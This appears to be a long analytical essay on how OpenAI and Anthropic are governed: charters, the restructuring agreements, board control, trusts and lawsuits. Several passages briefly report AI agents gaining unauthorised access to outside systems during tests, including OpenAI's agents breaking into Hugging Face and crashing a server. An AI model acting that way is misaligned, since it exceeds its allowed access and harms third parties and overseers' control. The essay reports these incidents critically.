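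The "long-term safety" principle in OpenAI's charter contains the charter's only promise that specifies both an event and the action OpenAI would take in response. OpenAI was worried that a race in the last stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions. It promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

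The reasoning behind this clause is good. If two labs are racing, each has a reason to skip tests because the other might finish first. Once the lab that is behind drops out, the leader can take another six months to test. But it is difficult to get a lab to admit that it is behind.

### Would OpenAI ever have to stop?

OpenAI did not say in the Charter who decides whether a rival is close to building AGI. By default OpenAI's own managers would decide, and they have the most to lose if the answer is yes.

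Suppose Tern Labs, the invented company from earlier sections, has made the same promise. Tern gives its main rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 70% chance. The rival passes the two-year test, but Tern expects to finish first, so it carries on. If the rival has made the promise too and thinks it is ahead, it also carries on, and the race continues without either company breaking its promise.

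OpenAI's position in 2026 resembles Tern's. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, OpenAI's closest competitors probably have a better-than-even chance of building one within two years, which would meet the Charter's suggested threshold. But he evidently doesn't expect them to build one before OpenAI does.

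If Anthropic pulled ahead, OpenAI would have to decide whether it was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". Anthropic's legal purpose and its trust count in its favour. Its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, but OpenAI could hardly disqualify it for that, because OpenAI's own models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July, in what Not For Private Gain considers the most serious incident of this kind. On a fair reading Anthropic qualifies, and if it doesn't, it is hard to think of a large developer that would. OpenAI could more easily refuse on the grounds that Anthropic isn't "value-aligned", since it could always find some disagreement about who should have access to powerful AI.

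"Assist" is just as open to interpretation. At a minimum, OpenAI might stop training its most advanced models and share its safety research. On a more demanding reading, it would lend the rival its engineers and computing capacity, or hand over its models. The rival would have to accept the help, and competition authorities might object to an agreement that takes one of the largest AI developers out of the market. Investors and employees, who own about three-quarters of OpenAI Group, would also lose a great deal of money. None of them held stock in 2018, when OpenAI made the promise, so keeping it would be much more expensive now.

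The 2025 agreements could still overcome the investors' objections to dropping out of a dangerous race. Under them, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, and whether to drop out looks like such a question. But OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", and a director who wanted to continue could describe the decision as one of business strategy.

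OpenAI has said little in 2026 about whether it would honour the clause. In April, Altman published five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described this as rewriting the company's principles. None contains a promise to stop competing. Altman comes closest in *Our principles* (2026) when he expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before OpenAI goes further. He seems to mean a joint pause after which OpenAI resumes, whereas in 2018 OpenAI promised to give up its own attempt. His first principle, to resist the concentration of power, could even give OpenAI a reason not to help whichever lab is ahead.

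In a policy document that June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that these five principles guide its work and did not mention the Charter. The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in September. OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise, but as far as the public record shows, it has not prepared to carry it out either.

Delaware and California have given OpenAI's Charter some indirect legal support. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes terms under which OpenAI Group will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California's terms only require the company to publish the Charter, which they describe as containing the principles the company will use. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement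 on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The coalition welcomed the concession but thought the promise to stop and assist would bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the company's certificate, which it isn't. California gets advance notice if the Foundation agrees to change the mission in the certificate, but not if OpenAI edits the Charter.

### The missing word "safely"

American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax return. Gioino (2026) collected OpenAI's versions for Fortune in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

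| Tax years | Main aim | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity; help the world build safe AI | (first version) |
| 2018–2019 | The same | OpenAI drops a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | The same | Minor rewording |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself, where before it would help the world build it |
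| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | OpenAI adds "safely" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | OpenAI drops "safely", the reference to safe AI, and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |

OpenAI filed the 2024 version of its mission statement in November 2025, just after the restructuring. Fortune's list of the statements shows the word "safely" only for 2022 and 2023, although Fortune reported that it had been in every filing before the 2024 one. The versions before 2022 referred to "safe" AI, so 2024 was still the first year without any mention of safety.

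Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the change, thought it showed that OpenAI was putting profit above safety. He also expected it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither of their missions mentions it. OpenAI said its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity".

OpenAI's removal of "safely" from the mission on its tax return matters less in law than the headlines suggested. A tax return reports a charity's mission but does not set it. The new wording matches the mission statements in the 2018 Charter and the nonprofit's certificate, neither of which included the word. OpenAI's safety duties now come from more specific terms in the 2025 agreements. Ebrahim's criticism still has merit where those terms don't apply. Someone accusing a director of neglecting safety could once have quoted the nonprofit's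 own description of its mission in court, but the director can now answer that a fast release also benefits humanity.

OpenAI dropped the phrase about financial return in the same year, but that phrase received less attention. It described a real feature of the organisation, and that feature was disappearing at about the same time.

### The end of the profit cap

In 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above the caps belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit. If AGI turned out to be worth more than the rest of the economy, most of that wealth would go to the nonprofit for humanity's benefit.

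Investors came to dislike the caps on their profits. In late 2024 they put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company without caps, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*. OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit had reportedly owned about 2% of the business, plus its claim on all profits above the caps. In exchange, it received 26% of the stock, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which gives it the right to extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

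Whether this was a good trade for the charity depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not disclosed the final caps, so the following figures use a hypothetical limit of $5 trillion on what all the other owners together could take. They exclude the warrant because its size is also undisclosed.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
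| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $6.8 trillion | about $1.8 trillion | about $1.8 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $15 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

With these numbers, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement unless OpenAI becomes worth more than about $6.8 trillion. Above that value the nonprofit does much worse, and OpenAI designed the caps for those outcomes. A different limit would change the threshold but not the pattern.

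The caps also encouraged caution somewhat by limiting what investors could earn from winning a race. An investor who had already reached her cap gained nothing from more speed. Now every owner, including the Foundation, gains from further growth. Not For Private Gain raised particular concern about the warrant, because it rewards the Foundation for rapid growth even though the Foundation is supposed to be able to order a delay.

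### The 2025 agreements as a legal instrument

California's agreement is a six-page memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection with largely the same conditions. She acted for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom her office identified as "all of humanity".

The most important promise limits what directors may consider. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says OpenAI Group's certificate must require its directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". For these decisions only, this stricter duty replaces the usual duty of a PBC's directors to balance competing interests.

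Tern's choice in March was between releasing its model and spending three more months on tests, at a cost of $200 million in profit. If Tern were an ordinary PBC, its directors could lawfully go either way. Under OpenAI's rule, they would have to ignore the $200 million. They could still release the model if they believed it was safe enough and would do a lot of good. They might even bring the money back in by arguing, based on the Charter's clause on technical leadership, that Tern must earn it to stay at the cutting edge. The rule makes it unlawful to base the decision on profit, but directors can often find a lawful reason for the same decision.

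Other terms protect the structure. The Foundation must approve in writing any change to OpenAI Group's mission and most new shares with a vote on directors, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) keeps the authority to halt a model release. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
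- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate
- an amendment that materially weakens the Foundation's special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

This notice gives the attorney general three weeks to ask questions and, if necessary, to ask a judge to stop the transaction, but it does not give him a veto. He may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the three weeks do not begin until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. That is still short compared with Delaware's review of the original restructuring, which took more than a year and required an outside financial adviser.

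OpenAI Group must also publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. The memorandum doesn't specify what the report must contain, set a publication date or require an audit. More useful information may come out in private, because senior managers of OpenAI Group must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year.

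If OpenAI breaks a promise, the attorney general can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines. This is better in one respect than the outside board's contract in the previous section, under which Tern could pay a $50 million penalty and release its model anyway. A judge can order a company to comply, and a company that defies the order faces much worse consequences than a fixed penalty. But the attorney general first has to discover and prove the breach, which could take months, and millions of people can be using a model within a day of its release.

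He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his rights. Both attorneys general made their consent conditional and can seek a court's help if OpenAI fails to meet the conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. In theory, either could go further and challenge the restructuring itself. That gets harder every year, as more people buy shares in the new company and a judge becomes less willing to undo their purchases.

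The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI cannot end it alone, but a future attorney general could agree to end it, and no member of the public would be entitled to object. This is plausible because attorneys general are elected politicians, and the memorandum begins with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California. An official who values those things may be reluctant to take the company to court over an ambiguous safety decision.

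### The first year of compliance

The fullest public assessment of OpenAI's record is Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report, which reviews 20 commitments. Staff at two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, wrote the report, and they consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. The counts below come from their ratings.

| Rating in September 2026 | Commitments | Examples |
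| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | OpenAI keeps its headquarters in California and the Charter on its website |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
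| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up only of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation; the annual report |

Even hostile reviewers found no clear breach, but they could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. By "presumed compliant" they mostly meant that they knew of no evidence to the contrary. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, for example, whether its managers attend their quarterly meetings.

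The rating on the mission-only rule shows how hard such a promise is to enforce. Not For Private Gain doubts that OpenAI has been following the rule, largely because of the Hugging Face attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. This looks careless, but to prove a breach, the attorney general would have to show that directors took part in these decisions and weighed something other than the mission. Employees seem to have made most of the decisions, and recklessness alone doesn't prove that anyone considered stockholders' interests.

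OpenAI has since addressed some of the criticisms. It announced new safeguards in August, promised to update its framework for dangerous capabilities, and put its investigation of the attack under the SSC's oversight. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had already testified in May that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and met no resistance. On September 9 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy on its 2017 grant, as the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. His appointment settled one of the two open items about six weeks before the deadline.

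A harsher assessment, the *OpenAI Report Card*, appeared once the agreements were a year old. It found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. It also criticised the company for removing the word "safety" from its mission and for dissolving four safety teams over about two years, and noted that California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face attack.

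Some of these criticisms overstate what the agreements require. The memorandum obliges OpenAI Group to supply the people and technology that the Foundation reasonably asks for, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. It does not oblige the Foundation to ask, so the Foundation could leave the SSC without staff without breaking any promise. The report card is therefore wrong to say that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly.

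OpenAI had also not published its annual report by September 2026, though the first full year after the restructuring would not end until late October. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, when the SSC has used its powers, and what the company would do under its promise to stop and assist. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to answer any of these questions, so a report mostly about its products and charitable grants could meet the obligation.

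### Who can enforce a charitable promise: *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024 to enforce its original promise. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by building a business on top of the nonprofit. He wanted up to $150 billion paid into OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Michigan Public (2026).

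A donor usually cannot sue a charity just because he dislikes what it has become, so Musk needed a special right to sue. One option was to become a relator, a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue on the state's behalf. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for this status in California, but the attorney general turned them down in April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk therefore had to argue that he had made his own gifts for a specific charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given the money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

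The court never decided whether Musk's claims against OpenAI had merit. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, an Oakland jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Counted back from his lawsuit, those limits gave cut-off dates of August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete,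 or at least he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. The judge treated this as a factual dispute and left it to the jury, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). He is right that the verdict did not clear OpenAI of abandoning its mission. But the time limit shows a serious weakness in private enforcement, because OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps over several years. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have answered that the nonprofit was still in charge and that investors' profits were capped. By the time those defences had weakened, it was too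 late to sue over the first step.

Musk's motives were another weakness. He had proposed taking control of OpenAI in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the lawsuit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Cases like this cost so much that the people able to bring them will often be rivals with something to gain. The jury did not decide OpenAI's argument that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

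The lawsuit did reveal information that the 2025 agreements had not. Kolter described the two delayed models in his testimony, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group "ensures safety" while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor's description is odd because the nonprofit has a committee that can halt a release, and the public would probably not have heard it without a trial.

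### Suing a public benefit corporation

Delaware's PBC statute gives stockholders a separate right to sue over the directors' balancing duty. Under Section 367 of the state's General Corporation Law, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, stock worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2%. Customers, employees and members of the public cannot use this right, even if the company exists to benefit them.

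At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation at the time of the Musk trial, the 2% stake needed to sue would be worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft own that much, but very few others do. If OpenAI listed on a stock market, shares worth $2 million would be enough. It is also unclear whether the 2% threshold would apply to a suit over OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions, because that rule replaces the duty to balance competing interests.

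Anthropic's listing in November 2026 lowered the stake its shareholders need to sue over its public benefit. This matters more at Anthropic than it would at OpenAI, because no attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the one with OpenAI to enforce. A foundation that thinks Anthropic is neglecting its public benefit could buy $2 million of stock, a fifteenth of what Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI in 2017, and sue.

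A legal challenge to a board's decision to release a model would probably fail. Under section 365, directors satisfy their duty if they are informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve their decision. A board that read its safety team's warnings, discussed them for an afternoon and then released the model would usually meet that standard.

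## The power to choose directors: the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

Courts rarely second-guess an informed board, so the people on the board matter more than the exact wording of their duties. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust get most of their power from choosing those people, which both do through special shares. Both companies have stock called Class N, but the Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N shares, while Anthropic's Class N stock has no vote and most of its holders are business partners.

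### OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025

Until October 2025, OpenAI's business was a limited liability company. Its investors could receive capped profits, but they didn't elect anyone to run it. The nonprofit controlled the entity that managed the business, so the nonprofit's board was in charge however small the nonprofit's share of the profits was.

The restructuring turned the business into a corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. A corporation's stockholders elect its directors unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the stock, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If every share had carried an equal vote for directors, the other holders could have outvoted the Foundation by almost three to one.

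Only the holder of OpenAI's Class N shares can appoint directors, and the Foundation holds all of those shares. If the Foundation sold half of its ordinary stock to pay for grants, its stake would fall to 13%, but it would still appoint the whole board.

The Foundation's power to remove directors is less clear. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the agreement with California confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. But according to *Not For Private Gain*, the Foundation shares the power to remove them. Both can be right if other stockholders also have some way to dismiss a director. Investors could then remove a director they disliked, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

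Class N stock would give the Foundation little control over the board if the company could bypass it, for example by creating a new class of stock that also votes on directors. To guard against this, the 2025 agreements require the Foundation's written approval for such changes and, for the most serious ones, three weeks' notice to California's attorney general.

These approvals are a weaker check than they appear, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If those nine, as company directors, proposed a new class of shares, they would vote on it again as Foundation directors and could outvote the two who serve only the Foundation. The attorney general's three weeks matter most here, because he is the only person in the process whom neither board chose.

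The Foundation can also intervene in model releases without replacing anyone. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, normally makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protected the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

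### What a stock-market listing could change at OpenAI

Selling shares to the public would not by itself weaken the Foundation's power to appoint directors through Class N. Suppose the Foundation owns 260 of OpenAI's 1,000 ordinary shares, and OpenAI sells 100 new ones. The Foundation's stake falls from 26% to about 23.6%, but it still appoints every director.

The danger is that a company may renegotiate voting power before it goes public. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's founders had no extra voting power until the company prepared to list. OpenAI's managers could ask for something similar and plausibly argue that it would protect the mission from impatient investors. They would need the Foundation's written approval to create new shares with votes on directors. If the change weakened Class N, the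 attorney general would also get three weeks' notice. Anthropic's founders did not have to notify any attorney general.

Stock exchanges also relax some of their rules for a "controlled company", where a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors. OpenAI would probably qualify, because one holder elects its entire board. It would then not need an independent committee to nominate directors, although it has promised California that a majority of its directors will be independent.

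A stock market listing would give outsiders more information about how a lab is governed. Aprill said it was hard to know how well OpenAI is governed because the company does not have to publish much. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its share classes and the rights attached to them, and can face lawsuits if the description is misleading. Much of what the public knows about control of Anthropic comes from its prospectus for investors.

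### The trust as Anthropic designed it in 2023

Anthropic began as a company whose stockholders elected the board, and its founders later added a trust to oversee it. In 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round, Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold.

John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explained the trust's design on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Wilson Sonsini later represented Anthropic in its listing, so their account is friendly. They regard the trust as Anthropic's main addition to the usual public benefit corporation, because it is supposed to choose directors who will put safety ahead of profit when it matters.

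Anthropic designed the trust's power to grow in stages. Late in 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors, and Anthropic expected this to rise to three of five. The certificate set the deadline for the last stage at the earlier of May 24, 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The gradual start gave the company time to correct mistakes in an untested arrangement, but it also left the trust weakest while Anthropic was raising its first billions and choosing its largest investors.

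A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a careless trustee, so someone else must be able to enforce it. Anthropic's trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. That protects the company if the trustees misuse their position. But stockholders are more likely to sue over too much caution than too little.

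The company must also notify the trust before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examined the certificate as it stood shortly before the listing. The certificate required advance notice if, for example, Anthropic was going to transfer a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, or if a majority of its shares was about to change hands. The trust could not veto such a step directly and would have to get its directors to vote against it, whereas the OpenAI Foundation can block some changes by refusing to sign.

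### The trustees and their directors

Anthropic wanted five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its founders helped select the first group. The trustees have since elected their successors in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms. The table lists the original five and the appointments up to January 2026.

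| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Global health | From 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 to 2024 |
| Jason Matheny | National security and technology policy | 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security policy | From 2025 |
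| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs; former justice of California's Supreme Court | From January 2026 |

Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment as Bahl and Robinson left. The trust then had three members, two fewer than intended, and Shah was the only founding trustee remaining. Christiano, the only technical safety researcher among the founding trustees, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

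The trust was also slow to fill its seats on Anthropic's board. The board grew to seven seats, four of which belong to the trust. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. He joined Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and software executive Jay Kreps, which gave the trust's appointees a majority for the first time. Kreps stepped down in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to loops.

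The empty seat left the board with three directors from the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors had elected. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted that month to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei would have decided. The trust could have prevented such a tie by filling the seat.

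Earlier versions of the certificate also required certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director whom the investors chose. On a board of seven, 61% means five people, so the trust's majority of four would not have been enough on its own. Anthropic had removed this rule from the certificate by October 2026.

### The five classes of stock at the listing

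When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave its founders and employees new voting rights. The table shows who can vote on what, according to the registration statement Anthropic filed in October.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
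| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's trust elects four directors, a majority of the board. The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies only to the other directors. Together, the trust and the founders can choose every director, leaving none for public investors to choose (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

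The Class F share does not carry a fixed number of votes. If the other shares have *A* votes in total, Class F has *F* votes, where

*F* = 0.501 × (*F* + *A*), so *F* ≈ 1.004 × *A*.

If all other shares carry 10 billion votes, Class F carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then sells another billion Class A shares, Class F rises to about 11.04 billion votes, and the founders still have 50.1%. Their voting power therefore does not shrink as the company raises money, as it would if they relied on a large block of ordinary stock.

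Each founder who remains in the group has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven can therefore outvote all the other stockholders combined. At the end of September, the seven also held about 1.7 billion Class A shares, which carry ordinary votes, counting certain stock options. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if six founders remained and split three to three, and Class A holders voted 60% to 40% in favor, the final result would also be 60% to 40%.

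The founders' power is meant to end. Once most of them have gone, the Class F share disappears and the board divides into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An investor who wanted new directors would then have to win elections over several years. The trust would keep its majority and no longer share power with a bloc of founders. It may therefore not be at its strongest until years from now, which would be a problem if the most dangerous decisions come sooner.

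Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and does not require its nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. She can therefore help nominate directors, which an independent trust might have been expected to do alone, but she cannot make the trustees accept a candidate for the board seats they fill.

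It is less clear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and a majority of directors could order the managers to wait. But unless a rule requires managers to bring the decision to the board, the directors would first need to find out that there was a decision to make.

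### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic built an override into the trust from the beginning. It said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained more seats. Anthropic reasonably argued that the trust was an experiment and that the trustees might be wrong about something important. No one else could correct them, since they choose their own successors.

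The later disagreement about the override is partly due to differences in dates. In early October 2026, loops found nothing in the certificate that let other stockholders overrule the trust. One clause allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock, but only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. This is consistent with Anthropic's 2023 statement.

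Three weeks later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the new registration statement and concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gave a similar warning about an alliance between them. They were describing a different structure from the one loops had examined. Anthropic introduced the founders' Class F share and the employees' Class E stock with the listing, and loops had predicted that it would rewrite the certificate again just before then. The fact that September's certificate contained no override is therefore not evidence against Mowshowitz's reading of October's filing.

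The filing also suggests that the trust's power is not absolute. Anthropic says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors. The company has also planned for the possibility that Class T stock ceases to exist or passes to someone who is not bound by the mission. In either case, The Standard reported, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Anthropic said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

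If Mowshowitz is right, the listing shifted the power to act against the trust from large investors to people who work at Anthropic, the company it oversees. Under the original design, the obvious danger was that large investors would buy or assemble enough votes to abolish the trust, and Amazon and Google had put billions into Anthropic by 2024. A takeover by impatient investors is now much harder because outside investors cannot buy the founders' share or the employees' special stock, and strategic partners mostly hold stock without a vote.

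The trust's strength depends on how large a majority the employees need. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had an equal vote and a simple majority were enough, 2,651 of them could join the founders to defeat the trust. In a company with a popular chief executive, the trustees could not count on much support. If the threshold were 85%, about 800 employees could save the trust by refusing. Neither number comes from Anthropic. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the trust should first look for the actual threshold and for any rule about how long the founders and employees must wait before their vote takes effect. The wait matters because a trust that loses its power six months after a dispute can still stop a release in the meantime.

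Another unpublished document, a Voting Agreement mentioned in the certificate, might restrict the trustees even without a formal override. The trust appears to be a party to it, and loops suggested that it could require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. loops asked Anthropic to publish both this agreement and the trust agreement, and thought the company might do so during the listing. The Voting Agreement could be harmless, since companies often use such contracts to record which investor may fill which seat.

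### An overseer that wants a new chief executive

A dispute over the chief executive tests both structures, because he is the person most able to resist an overseer. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust each decide that their company's chief executive should be removed, and he wants to stay. Assume everyone votes and a simple majority decides each vote, although a chief executive would normally be expected not to vote on his own job.

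At OpenAI, the quickest way is for the company's own board to dismiss him. If its members are the nine people who also sit on the Foundation's board, five votes are enough. But suppose five of the nine support him, and he survives by 5 to 4.

His four opponents can take the matter to the Foundation's board, where the two directors who serve only the Foundation also have votes. If both of them want to remove him, his opponents have a majority of six out of eleven. The Foundation can then use its Class N shares to remove him as a director and replace the company directors who protected him, and the new board can dismiss him. Microsoft and the other investors have no say in appointing the replacements.

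The two extra directors make a difference only when the company's board is divided almost evenly. If six of the nine had supported the chief executive, his opponents would have had only five of the Foundation's eleven votes, even with both extra directors. The Foundation has strong powers over the company's board, but the two boards have mostly the same members, so it could use those powers in few disagreements.

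Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, directly. They have to work through the board, after first agreeing among themselves by whatever majority their trust agreement requires. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a company spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust had no power over employees, including the chief executive and the president. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

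If the trust's four directors vote to dismiss Amodei and the founders' three directors support him, he loses 4 to 3. But the trust's directors owe their duties to the company and do not have to follow the trust's instructions. One of them might honestly think that dismissing him would harm both Anthropic and its mission. If she votes with the founders' three, the attempt fails. The trust can replace her and try again, but by then everyone in the company would know what it was trying to do.

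The vacancy on the board would have made the dismissal harder in October. With only three directors from the trust, the vote would have been tied. Amodei's conflict of interest would have stopped him from breaking the tie, but a tie would have been enough to defeat the dismissal. If he had not voted, the trust's directors would have won by 3 votes to 2.

Amodei could also kehis seat on the board after losing his job, because stockholders as a whole elect him as a director and the founders control that vote. He and his sister are two of the seven founders. If they persuaded two others, they could use the Class F share to re-elect him. If enough employees joined them, they could also try to overrule the trust.

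| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The overseer decides to act | Six of the Foundation's eleven directors must agree | The trustees must agree, by the majority in their trust agreement |
| The company's board dismisses him | Five of nine directors; five supporters could block it | Four of seven directors; any one of the trust's four could block it by joining the other three |
| The overseer replaces directors who refuse | The Foundation can replace any of them | The trust can replace only its own four |
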